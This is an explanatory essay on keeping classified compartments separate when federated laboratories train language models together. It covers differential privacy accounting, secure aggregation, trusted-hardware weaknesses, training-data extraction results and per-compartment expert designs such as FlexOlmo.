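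Other attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that redirects the security processor's memory traffic during start-up, so that key protections are never initialised. The software that hosts the protected machine can then read and change its memory. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert connections meant for attested hardware to a compromised machine, which might then receive a site's data. None of the seven countermeasures they tested prevented this.

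A laboratory uses trusted hardware to protect its updates from the people who run the aggregator, but those people can reach the memory slots, since a guarded building only keeps strangers out. The hardware is useful against a remote intruder if the operators patch it, but it is a poor choice as the only barrier between two compartments. Guo and colleagues reached a similar view from the record of known vulnerabilities, most of which break confidentiality. They propose using such hardware only to prove that each party ran the agreed software, and using other methods to keep data secret. Combined with masking, this would let a site check that the aggregator sent everyone the same unaltered model, and the masks would keep the site's update hidden even if the chip's protection failed.

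### The sum still comes out

All four methods aim to match a perfectly honest intermediary who collects the updates, adds them up, releases the total and forgets the rest. Better cryptography brings them closer to that ideal, but it cannot reduce what can be learned from the total, because the methods are designed to release it.

In the cell study, Faes and colleagues could predict donors' ancestry from their scores on the released gene patterns with an AUC of 0.81, and secure aggregation did not lower it. They advise treating both the released result and the messages that produced it as potentially revealing.

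Bonawitz and colleagues say their protocol aims to hide who typed a particular word from the server, which may still learn that somebody in the group typed it. For a phone keyboard, that is most of what privacy means. But if the word is the code name of a weapons programme, hiding which laboratory typed it hardly helps.

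## Limiting what the finished model reveals with differential privacy

A federation has to change how it trains the model to keep the finished version from revealing a weapons programme's code name. Training must limit how much any protected unit, such as a document, can influence the model, and add random noise to mask the influence that remains. Differential privacy quantifies the resulting protection, which can be excellent for a single document but almost worthless for a fact repeated across much of the archive.

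### Clip, add noise, keep count

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, describe it roughly like this:

1. The trainer draws a random batch, which each record enters with probability *q*.
2. It computes every record's gradient separately and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*. This is clipping.
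3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every entry of the sum. The noise has standard deviation *zC*, where *z* is the noise multiplier.
4. It uses the noisy sum to update the weights, and draws the next batch.

Suppose *C* is 1 and three records have gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (−6, 8). Clipping shrinks the first from length 5 to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8), and shrinks the third to (−0.6, 0.8). The second stays the same because its length is already below 1. The sum is then (0.3, 2.0). With *z* = 1 the noise might be (0.7, −0.4), so the trainer uses (1.0, 1.6). Removing any one record would change the sum before noise by at most 1, and the noise in each entry is typically about that large, so an observer can't be sure whether the record was included. Without clipping, a record's gradient could have any length, so no fixed amount of noise could hide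 every record.

Each step leaks a little, so the total leakage has to be tracked. *PRECAD* (2021) does this with *Gaussian differential privacy*, which expresses the total as a single parameter, μ. Deciding whether a record was in the data must be at least as hard as deciding whether a number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with standard deviation 1. An observer who starts at even odds is then right at most Φ(μ/2) of the time, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

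If every record is used in every step, *T* steps give μ = √T/z. At *z* = 1, the observer is right at most 69% of the time after one step and 92% after eight. After a hundred steps, the limit is so close to 100% that it offers no protection.

Random batches improve this a great deal, because the observer doesn't know which steps used the record. Hayes and colleagues give the approximation

ε ≈ q·√(T·log(1/δ)) / z.

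Doubling the noise halves epsilon, and quadrupling the number of steps doubles epsilon. The formula is useful for seeing such trade-offs but unsafe for certifying a training run. With the settings of VaultGemma, a Google model discussed below, it gives an epsilon of about 0.1, while Google's numerical accounting gives 2. The approximation is inaccurate when the noise multiplier is as low as VaultGemma's.

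The proof for DP-SGD assumes an observer who sees every noisy update and knows every record except the one in question. This assumption suits a federation, where another site may see and know nearly that much. The guarantee holds no matter what the observer later does with the output.

### Who adds the noise

Anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, so it matters who draws the random numbers. There are three main arrangements:

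| Who adds the noise | Whom a site must trust | Noise in the sum of three updates |
|---|---|---|
| The aggregator, after adding up the updates | The aggregator, which could keep the noiseless sum | 1 |
| Every site, in full | Nobody else | 1.7 |
| Every site adds a share, under secure aggregation | The other sites, to add their shares | 1, or 1.2 to allow for one curious site |

A site that adds all the noise its own records need can check its protection itself. If all *n* sites do this, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation √n times as large as if only one site's noise were added. That factor is about 32 for a thousand phones and 1.7 for three laboratories, so a small federation can avoid having to trust anyone with fairly little extra noise.

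Splitting the noise among participants brings the total back down. *Optimal Client Sampling in Federated Learning with Client-Level Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Xu, Hu and Kotevska, 2025) describes a version in which each of *r* participants adds noise with 1/*r* of the required variance, and secure aggregation hides the lightly protected individual updates. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains that this works even against a malicious aggregator, provided every participant adds its share correctly.

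With three sites, that condition needs adjusting because Site A knows its own noise and can subtract it, which leaves two-thirds of the variance. Each site must therefore add half the required variance instead of a third. If two sites might collude, the third must add the full amount, so dividing the noise among the sites no longer reduces how much each must add.

Local noise can also be combined with secret sharing. In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each participant adds noise to its gradient and then splits the noisy gradient among several servers. An attacker would need every server's share to reconstruct one participant's gradient, and that gradient would still be noisy. This is probably the most robust arrangement for a federation of three laboratories, since it doesn't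 rely on cryptography alone.

### What counts as one unit

DP-SGD protects whatever the trainer clips as one piece, which could be a stretch of text, a document, or a site's entire update. A secret that spans several pieces, such as the covert meeting described in eight reports, gets less protection, and that protection quickly becomes very weak as the number of pieces grows.

Suppose a model is trained with ε = 1 per document and a fact appears in 20 documents. The bound for the fact is ε = 20, so an observer's odds that it is true could rise by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. Someone who thought the fact had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could end up with odds of 485 to 1 in favour. Delta also grows, by a factor of (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for *k* documents. Here that factor is about 282 million, which turns a delta of one in ten billion into about 3%.

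Under Gaussian accounting, the guarantee weakens less dramatically for groups, because a group of *k* records has *k* times the μ of one record. If a run has μ = 0.2 per document, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.7 at δ = 0.00001, an observer who starts at even odds can be right at most 54% of the time about one document, 84% about ten and 98% about twenty. Reaching those limits requires all the documents' gradients to point the same way, and the gradients of twenty reports of one fact will at least partly align.

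Privacy loss also adds up when different sites hold copies of the same record. If the sites' data don't overlap, the largest epsilon at any site applies to the whole system, as in Kammüller's decomposition theorem. But Xu and colleagues point out that when two groups hold the same record, its bound is the sum of their epsilons. If all three laboratories hold the same cable, perhaps without knowing that they share it, and each trains with ε = 1, the cable's bound is 3.

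### Hiding a whole site

A federation across compartments would ideally treat an entire site as the protected unit, so that the model is almost the same whether or not the China site took part. Each site would train as usual, clip its whole update to length *C*, and add noise before sending it. This method works very badly with only three laboratories, although it works well with millions of phones.

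The noise has standard deviation *zC* in each of the model's *d* weights, so its total length is about zC√d. The sum of *n* clipped updates has length *nC* at most, and only if they all point the same way. The noise is therefore longer than the signal by a factor of at least about

z·√d / n.

For *z* = 1, the ratios are:

| Participants | One billion weights | An adapter with one million weights |
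|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,500 | 333 |
| 100 | 316 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Even this noise doesn't give a strong guarantee. Three laboratories would normally all take part in every round, so random selection can't hide any of them. After eight rounds, the length of Chandler's trial, epsilon is about 15 at δ = 0.00001. Reducing it to 1 would take a noise multiplier of about 10.6, which would multiply every figure in the table by about 10.6.

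The ratio overstates the damage because the noise spreads over all *d* directions, while useful gradients tend to lie in far fewer. Along the direction of the signal, the noise is *z/n* of the signal, or one-third for three sites that agree. A model that barely responds to most other directions could tolerate a lot of noise in them. If a designer could restrict training to 100 directions that matter, the ratio for three sites would fall to 3.3. But the designer has to choose those directions from public data, or use private data and increase epsilon, and unfamiliar secret material may need directions that don't show up in public data.

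As derived earlier, a small epsilon for a whole site also limits how much that site's data can improve the model, and no refinement avoids this limit. A laboratory that joins to contribute knowledge nobody else has will probably want to improve the model more than the limit allows.

Experiments on protecting whole participants have mostly used large populations. In the survey table that Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine reproduce, the studies that combined this protection with secure aggregation had as few as 40 participants and as many as 25 million. Nearly all of these studies trained small classifiers.

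Institutions that train a model together may have different privacy rules. Ordinary methods apply the strictest rule to everyone, which adds more noise than most partners need. In work done partly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), Xu and colleagues developed GDPFed, which sorts participants into groups by epsilon and adds only the noise each group requires. An extended version, GDPFed+, also discards the smallest entries of each group's noisy sum, together with their noise, and calculates how often to sample from each group.

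ORNL presents the method as suitable for small collaborations with just a few partners, but the experiments had between 600 and 6,000 participants. The number matters because the server receives a separate sum from each group. If three laboratories have three different rules, each group contains one laboratory, and its "sum" is that laboratory's own update. Secure aggregation then hides nothing, and the noise is the only protection.

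### VaultGemma and the price of private training

Records are a more promising unit to protect than sites because there are so many of them. The clearest demonstration is VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

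Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. If we count sequences instead of sites, the formula for noise relative to signal gives 0.04, close to the figure for a million phones. Batches this large make the training possible, and processing them took 2,048 of Google's AI chips.

The protected unit is only a single sequence, though, and preprocessing cuts long documents into several. A report of 10,000 tokens fills about ten sequences, so its bound is ε = 20. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. A one-sequence document that appears seven times has a bound of ε = 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of up to 1.2 million.

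A dataset of 13 trillion tokens holds about 12.7 billion sequences, and delta is close to one divided by that number. At that level, Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example program could publish a whole record. Gaussian noise doesn't fail that way, but a reviewer of classified training should probably ask for a smaller delta.

To test for memorisation, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, while every earlier Gemma model produced some. The privacy protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, and 51.8% on easy science questions, compared with 39.8% and 71.3% for the similar-sized Gemma 3. *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), puts its usefulness at the level of ordinary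 models from about five years earlier.

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how to divide a budget among model size, batch size and number of steps. According to Sinha and McKenna, private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training. Raising epsilon brings diminishing returns unless the amount of computing or data also increases. Google has also released its tools for clipping, noise and accounting, which Google Research describes in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

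Weapons laboratories can copy the software but can't match the amount of training data. Sandia's initial 150 million tokens would fill about 146,000 sequences of VaultGemma's length, less than a third of what VaultGemma used in a single training step. Private training at that scale means more noise relative to the signal, fewer steps or a higher epsilon.

The usual solution is to start from a public model, as the Chandler team did, and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on the sensitive data. NIST cites work in which language models fine-tuned with differential privacy were nearly as accurate as those fine-tuned without it. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a public image model and reached 61.9% accuracy at ε = 1 and 89.1% at ε = 10, compared with 93.9% without differential privacy.

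Fine-tuning works less well when the purpose is to teach a model new facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly too recent for it to know. They then had it write articles on those topics and counted the share of claims that the originals supported:

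| Model | Supported claims, AI topics |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, the model gained no measurable knowledge of the new topics and wrote false statements about what it had failed to learn. In a subset of better answers that people checked, the share of claims supported by the source fell from 54% without differential privacy to 32% at ε = 16. Standard measures of how well a model predicts text did not reveal the problem and sometimes gave the private model better scores. False statements are also a safety issue for a laboratory, because an engineer may act on an invented figure.

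In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their model pre-trained with differential privacy. On science articles, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims had support, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2 XL, which was released in 2019, before any of those articles existed.

### What a moderate epsilon still prevents

Since a small epsilon reduces accuracy so much, designers may consider a larger one, which may still protect the contents of a document. Often it is no secret that a certain test report is in the archive, and the concern is that someone could recover what it says. That usually takes much more information than learning whether the report is there.

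Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, prove a simple limit. Let κ be the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret closely enough without seeing the model. If training satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε, the chance after seeing the model is at most

κ·e^ε.

The protection therefore depends on how much the attacker already knows:

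| What the attacker must guess | Without the model | ε = 1, at most | ε = 4, at most | ε = 8, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten values | 10% | 27% | No limit | No limit |
| A four-digit number | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Ten random letters | 1 in 141 trillion | 1 in 52 trillion | 1 in 2.6 trillion | 1 in 47 billion |

An epsilon of 8 gives almost no assurance about whether a particular record was in the training data, but it protects a random password extremely well because there are so many possible passwords. The exact wording of a long report is probably safe for the same reason. But this epsilon doesn't protect a single measurement that a rival has already narrowed to ten values, and in weapons work that measurement may be the only part worth stealing.

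Hayes and colleagues tightened the limit for DP-SGD and built an attack that comes close to it. The attacker has a shortlist of candidate records and knows all the other data. For each candidate, the attacker computes the clipped gradient that record would have produced at every step and compares those gradients with the noisy updates. The attacker then guesses the candidate whose gradients align best. The method adapts the attack described earlier, on a report with one unknown measurement, to handle noise.

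With ten candidates, 100 steps, ε = 4 and the same δ, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time when each step used 1% of the records and about 32% when each used 99%. The upper limits on its success were about 20% and 35%. Two sites could therefore report the same ε and δ while one faced roughly twice the risk, so a reviewer also needs the sampling rate, the noise multiplier and the number of steps.

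Even a roughly correct copy of a record can do damage. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, limit how accurate any reconstruction can be on average. They first bound γ, the number of bits training reveals about one record, using only the sampling rates and noise multipliers, so a designer can do this before training starts. They then combine γ with an estimate of how unpredictable the records are.

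If training reveals γ bits about a record of *m* independent numbers drawn from a bell curve, the attacker's typical error must be at least 2^(−γ/m) times the error of the best guess made without the model. For example, if training reveals 100 bits about a record of 1,000 numbers, the error stays at 93% or more of its original size. If it reveals three bits about a record of one number, the error can fall to an eighth. Real images don't fit the bell-curve assumption as neatly, but on four image datasets the bounds still ruled out accurate reconstruction on average at some values of epsilon above 10.

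The result is an average over records, so an unusual record may be much less protected. It also assumes that the records are independent, which is not true of archives full of copies and summaries.

### When the pattern is the secret

Differential privacy hides what depends on one unit and lets a model learn what many units have in common. According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain.

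Many classified facts can be learned from more than one document in an archive. A missile's range appears in its specification, test reports, briefings and war plans, so deleting any one of those leaves the range just as easy to learn. Hundreds of reports may share timing and phrasing that reveal an agency has tapped a certain cable, even though none of them mentions the tap. Document-level differential privacy limits only how much each document can influence the model, so it offers little protection for a secret that many documents reveal.

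Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, gave VaultGemma the first half of about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. The model completed 7.6% of them exactly in one attempt and 9.8% when allowed five. The larger Gemma 2, trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9% in one attempt and 13.6% in five. One of VaultGemma's completions was the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string that nobody could guess.

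This is consistent with Google's guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues say. Google tested text sampled evenly from the training data, where most text is rare, while Diwan and colleagues deliberately looked for repeated text. They couldn't check how often the passages occur in VaultGemma's training data. Still, a test on evenly sampled text gives little evidence about whether a model would leak the secrets that appear most often in an archive.

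Repetition doesn't always lead to learning either. Ramesh and colleagues invented facts about the capitals of fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 occurrences per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even after 900 occurrences in total. VaultGemma answers some factual questions at ε = 2, probably because its very large batches reduce the effect of the noise. Epsilon alone therefore isn't enough to predict how many repetitions a model needs to learn a fact.

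Many widely repeated facts are ones the sites want to share. Three laboratories may all need the same material properties, and a model that hid them would be useless. But DP-SGD responds to how often information occurs and how strongly it affects the gradients, and neither indicates whether a recipient is cleared to know it. DP-SGD can therefore treat the range of a missile the same way as a harmless convention for formatting reports.

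### Fitting the protection to the secret

One remedy is to make the unit larger. Clipping each document as a whole, instead of each sequence, gives long documents the same protection as short ones. A designer could also treat all the documents about one programme as a single unit, which would protect the missile's range wherever they mention it. But having fewer units raises the noise relative to the signal. If 100,000 reports belong to 500 programmes, the noise-to-signal formula gives 63 for a model with a billion weights at *z* = 1, and 2 for an adapter with a million. Someone also has to assign every document to a programme, and a document that concerns three programmes belongs in all three units.

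Removing duplicates is an easier way to strengthen the protection. If an archive holds seven copies of a cable, deleting six reduces the cable's privacy bound from 7ε to ε. But software that looks for matching text will miss a summary, a translation or a briefing that gives the same number in different words. Duplicates held at different sites are even harder to find, because the search requires comparing files that the sites aren't allowed to show each other.

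Pufferfish, the framework in which the designer names the secrets, fits this problem better. In a variant called attribute privacy, the secret is a property of the whole dataset. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes this variant as protecting the output of a function of a sensitive attribute. For the missile, a designer could pair "the range is 400 km" with "the range is 600 km" and require the model to look nearly the same in both cases, however many documents state the range.

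But a Pufferfish guarantee for one release doesn't always extend to repeated releases. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) constructs a procedure that leaks nothing about a secret when it runs once but can reveal the entire dataset when it runs twice. Suppose there are two possible secrets. The procedure publishes the real dataset alongside a decoy, drawn at random from the datasets that would be plausible if the other secret were true, and always puts the dataset for the first secret on the left. An observer sees one plausible dataset for each secret and can't tell which is real. The second run will probably draw a different decoy, so the observer can identify the real dataset as the one that appears both times.

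Nobody would train a model this way, and Bai and colleagues call their examples pathological, but they show that nothing in the definition prevents such a collapse. They prove that guarantees which add up safely over repeated releases also need inequalities like those of differential privacy. Their solution rescales the epsilon of a differentially private method according to how strongly a secret influences the rest of the data. For a fact that shapes nearly every document, the rescaling will probably require almost as much noise as treating the whole archive as one unit.

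Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy*, adapt clipped, noisy training so that it limits how far changing the secret can shift each update and adds noise to match. This avoids the worst-case penalty for groups. To keep the calculation manageable, they measure leakage along one-dimensional slices of the output. But an attacker sees all the dimensions at once, and they point out that an average over slices can be small even when some directions are highly sensitive. A designer would have to show that the sliced guarantee is strong enough for the secret in question.

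Both approaches also depend on the designer describing how the secret relates to the data. That may be feasible for a missile's range. For a tapped cable, the designer has to predict which habits of wording and timing could expose the tap, and the guarantee doesn't cover any that are missed. The list of secrets would be among the most sensitive documents in the federation. And if the model behaves almost the same whether the missile's range is 400 or 600 km, it can't help anyone with a question whose answer depends on the range.

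## Keeping each compartment's learning in a separate part of the model

If all users receive the same weights, hiding a missile's range from everyone also hides it from the engineers who work on the missile. If different users instead run different weights, the engineers can use what the model learned from the missile's files, while everyone else runs weights that those files never influenced. This gives everyone else noninterference, meaning that their answers would have the same probabilities whatever the files had contained. Unlike differential privacy, noninterference has no epsilon to keep small, and it holds however many reports contain the secret.

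### One expert for each compartment

The most direct approach is to train a separate model for every access list. An analyst cleared for compartments A and B gets a model trained on public text, A and B. That model can't leak anything from C because it wasn't trained on any data from C. But with *m* compartments, this approach could require up to 2^m models.

| Compartments | Models, one per possible access list | Experts, one per compartment |
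|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 50 | About 1.1 quadrillion | 50 |

An agency needs models only for the lists its staff actually hold, so the real number may be much smaller. But half of all possible lists include A, and the model for each of those lists needs retraining when A's archive changes. With ten compartments, that could mean retraining 512 models.

Tiwari and colleagues start from a language model trained on public data and freeze its weights. Each compartment then needs only one expert, a separable part of the model trained on that compartment's data alone. The experts are adapters inserted throughout the frozen model. Retraining the whole model for each compartment worked at most 0.1% better. When a user asks a question, the system selects a few relevant experts (three by default) from those the user may access, runs them, and combines their outputs.

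Each expert can train at the site that holds its data, so no updates need to cross between compartments. If several sites hold the same compartment, they could train its expert together by federated averaging, a combination that Tiwari and colleagues propose as future work. Secure aggregation and differential privacy would then operate within one compartment, among people who are all allowed to see the result.

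### Selecting experts without using forbidden data

Models made of experts normally include a router, a small learned component that selects which experts process each piece of text. The router trains on all the data along with the experts, so it can leak information from that data even if the software blocks every forbidden expert.

Suppose C's files are mostly about titanium welding. The router learns to send questions about titanium to C's expert, so it never learns whether A's or B's expert handles them better. When the software blocks C's expert for an uncleared analyst, the router uses its scores for A's and B's experts, which would have been different if C's files had covered another subject. The analyst's answers therefore depend on C's files, even though C's expert never runs.

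Tiwari and colleagues replace the learned router with one of three rules:

- The user names the domain (compartment) that the question belongs to. The system looks up how well each permitted expert predicted sample text from that domain and takes the best ones. If the user isn't cleared for the named domain, the system stops with an error.
- The system uses BERT, a public model, to turn the user's text into a list of numbers, and compares it with an average list for each permitted domain. It picks the closest domains, with a bonus for those that have more training data.
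- When there are very many domains, the system sorts them into clusters in advance, finds the cluster closest to the user's text, and compares only the permitted domains inside it.

The paper presents all three as satisfying noninterference, but clustering probably doesn't. The system forms the clusters using every domain's data, so C's files can affect whether A and B end up together, and therefore whether a question close to A can draw on both experts or only A's. The system recalculates each cluster's centre from permitted domains alone, but that doesn't change which domains are in the cluster. A designer can avoid clustering, since comparing domains one by one adds no noticeable delay even with tens of thousands of them.

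### An example with three compartments

Suppose an analyst cleared for A and B but not C starts typing a sentence about a valve test. The system measures how similar the text is to each permitted compartment and gets 0.62 for A and 0.55 for B. A holds 30,000 reports and B holds 10,000, so they make up 75% and 25% of what this analyst may see. With the paper's default weight of 0.4 for size, the scores become 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.92 for A and 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65 for B. The percentages have to leave out C's reports, because otherwise both scores would fall whenever C's archive grew.

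Both experts run, because the limit is three. The system weights each by how well it predicted the text so far:

weight of expert *j* = P_j(text) / Σ P_i(text), summed over the selected experts only.

If A's expert gave the text a probability of 0.008 and B's gave it 0.002, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If A's expert then gives "failed" a 50% chance of being the next word and B's gives it 10%, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%.

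Replacing every report in C changes none of these numbers. The output depends only on the question, the access list, the frozen public model, and each permitted compartment's expert, average list and report count. The last three depend only on that compartment's data. Two versions of the archive that agree on A and B therefore give the same probabilities for every question, which is what noninterference requires.

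The output may contain information from both A and B, so it needs the combined label. *SecureLLM* (Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues, 2024), a project of MIT and the US Space Force, gives the example of a person cleared for A, B and C who wants to write to someone cleared only for A and B. The writer sets up the model with only the A and B parts, so the model has nothing from C to put in the message.

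### How much the experts help

Tiwari and colleagues tested GPT-2 on Reddit comments, treating 50 communities as compartments, and Meta's OPT model on 79 code repositories in five programming languages. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The public GPT-2 model averaged 55.5 on the comments. Ordinary training on all 50 communities, which isn't secure, lowered the average to 29.8.

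They then tried hundreds of randomly chosen access lists and compared perplexity with that of the public model:

| Data | Experts, one compartment open | Experts, all compartments open | One insecure model trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 11.5% lower | 38% lower | 48% lower |
| Code | Varies by language | 44% to 62% lower | About 75% lower |

The paper's gains of 38% to 62% therefore apply to users with access to every compartment. An analyst with access to only one of 50 compartments should expect a much smaller gain, partly because most of the test text came from compartments that analyst couldn't use.

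Access to many related compartments made up for most of this. When the test text came from a forbidden compartment but many others were open, the best gain was only 8 percentage points lower on Reddit and 4 points lower on Python code. A model can evidently predict a compartment's text quite well without having been trained on it, so a good guess about C isn't by itself evidence of a leak.

In the slowest case, generating 500 tokens took 10.6 seconds instead of 10.4, a delay of 1.9%. The test assumed 10,000 compartments and ran three experts on three GPUs at once. The delay is small because the system uses three times the hardware. Each GPU also needed 13% more memory. Merging the selected experts' weights into a single expert avoids the extra hardware but reduces the best gain on Reddit from 38% to 29%.

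### Copying the model upward

If a designer only has to separate levels, a simpler one-way design works. The low side trains a model on low data, and someone copies it to the high network. The high side trains the copy further on its own data and never sends back weights or anything else computed from that data, so high data can't affect the low side's model, whatever training method the high side uses. The high side can also retrain every weight instead of fitting all it learns into a small adapter.

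The Pentagon training plan that The Decoder described includes moving the companies' models up to the classified level for training. The transfer would be one-way only if the companies got back neither the retrained weights nor anything else computed from the classified data.

The low side cannot use anything the high side learns. If engineers on the high network find that the model has a material's melting point wrong, and their evidence is classified, the low model keeps the error. Even limited feedback from the high side carries information down, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. This would happen if the high side tested three low models on secret questions and told the low side which one to keep, or if it asked the low side to collect more documents about titanium.

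Training one expert per compartment applies the same design to several destinations. Each compartment receives a copy of the public model and adds its own part, and nothing returns to the public model. The design also extends to levels within a compartment, since a Top Secret expert can build on a frozen Secret one. One drawback is that whenever the low side replaces the public model, the experts built on the old one may need retraining, and commercial models now change every few months.

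### FlexOlmo

The largest test of separately trained experts is *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. The researchers started with a 7-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens of public text. They then trained a separate expert on each of seven other sets of text, such as news, academic papers and code, which stood in for closed archives. The combined model has 37 billion weights and uses about 20 billion of them at a time.

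Experts trained separately tend to diverge, and then they combine badly. In FlexOlmo, each owner trains its expert alongside a frozen copy of the public expert. Because all the experts are trained to work with the same public expert, they also work reasonably well with each other. In a smaller version with four experts, the average benchmark score was 38.8 without this training and 46.7 with it.

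FlexOlmo's router consists of separate rows, one for each expert. An owner starts its row from an average of its own documents and adjusts it using only its own data and the frozen public row. The router scores an expert by multiplying that expert's row with the text being processed. Deleting C's expert and row therefore leaves A's and B's scores exactly as they would have been if C had never joined.

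An optional last step breaks this guarantee. Each owner trains a classifier to pick out public documents that resemble its closed archive, and then the team adjusts all the rows together on those documents. A's row now depends on which public documents C chose, and C chose them using its secret files. Deleting C's expert afterwards doesn't undo the change. The step raised the full model's average score only from 51.3 to 52.4, so a classified federation can skip it with little loss in performance. Adjusting the rows separately for each access list would also be safe, but it brings back a smaller version of the 2^m problem.

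The paper reports a 41% average improvement over the public model, but the average scores rise from 42.4 to 52.4, a 24% increase. Training the experts separately also loses part of the benefit of joint training. The four-expert version scored 47.8 with the optional step, while a model trained jointly on the same data with twice the computing scored 51.5. When the joint model was trained with the same computing as the four-expert version, on half the data, it scored 46.3.

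Shi, Bhagia and colleagues also tried to extract training text by giving the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set. They counted a document as extracted if any of ten attempts nearly reproduced the text that followed. From the mathematics expert alone they extracted 1.6% of the documents, and from the combined model 0.7%. A public model that had never seen the documents scored 0.1%, because some text is easy to predict. An expert can evidently reproduce part of its compartment's archive, so its weights need the same protection as the files.

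### Designs that only reduce exposure

Some designs keep most of a compartment's influence in a separate part of the model but let a little into the weights everyone uses. They may suit a company that wants to make misuse harder, but they don't satisfy noninterference.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a shared core and small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module removes most of what the model learned about that subject. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the model with a module switched off closely matched models trained without that subject's data. This took one training run instead of five, at a fifth of the cost.

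Restricted text still affects the shared core, however. In the main experiment with 800 million weights, each batch of restricted text updated its own module and, half the time, the core as well. Even if that probability were set to zero, restricted text would still influence the core, because the method also switches on a random module during some of the core's own training so that the core learns to work with modules attached. The core's updates on those batches depend on the module's weights, which were trained on restricted text. A designer would have to turn off both features to get an exact guarantee that restricted text doesn't affect the core.

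One of the paper's comparison methods already gives that guarantee when the labels are correct. It trains the core on unrestricted data only, freezes it, and then trains an adapter for each subject. Roland and colleagues found that it did about as well as their own method when one adapter was active, and worse when several were. They caution that the small amounts of restricted text they used favoured adapters.

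Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) object in *DOMBA* that a model trained on a single compartment has too little text to learn from. They divide the compartments into two halves and train a model on each. To produce a word, they rescale the two models' probabilities and take roughly the lower one. Suppose the first model gives the code name "Heron" a probability of 60% because it trained on C's files, while the second gives it 0.01%. An ordinary average would be about 30%, but DOMBA's result stays near 0.01%. For users with access to a compartment, both models train on its data, so its vocabulary remains available.

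With film reviews and recipes standing in for restricted documents, DOMBA predicted permitted text much better than separate models did:

| Method | Perplexity, recipes | Perplexity, film reviews | Secret-guessing attack (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model per compartment | 27.9 | 54.2 | Nothing to find |
| DOMBA | 16.9 | 42.5 | 0.54 and 0.62 |
| One insecure model | 15.6 | 41.6 | 0.81 and 0.83 |

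The comparison used a 2018 model with 117 million weights and an average of about 1,000 recipes or 450 reviews per compartment. A current model starts with far more general knowledge and might need less help from other compartments.

DOMBA's protection is also one-sided. It stops C's files from making a word much more likely, but if they make a word less likely, the user gets the lower probability. Segal and colleagues also assume that the two halves share no secrets. If a specification and a war plan both give a missile's range, their compartments must go in the same half. An archive full of cross-references may be impossible to divide without putting the same secret in both halves.

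*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes leaving a shared model's weights unchanged and steering its internal signals according to the user's permissions. It argues that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from general ability without damaging the model. That is a reasonable objection to splitting a model after joint training, but designs like FlexOlmo avoid the problem by keeping the data apart from the start. If the shared model has trained on restricted data, steering it leaves that data's influence in weights that every user runs.

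| Design | Where restricted data can reach an uncleared user | Exact guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, without clustering | Nowhere | Yes |
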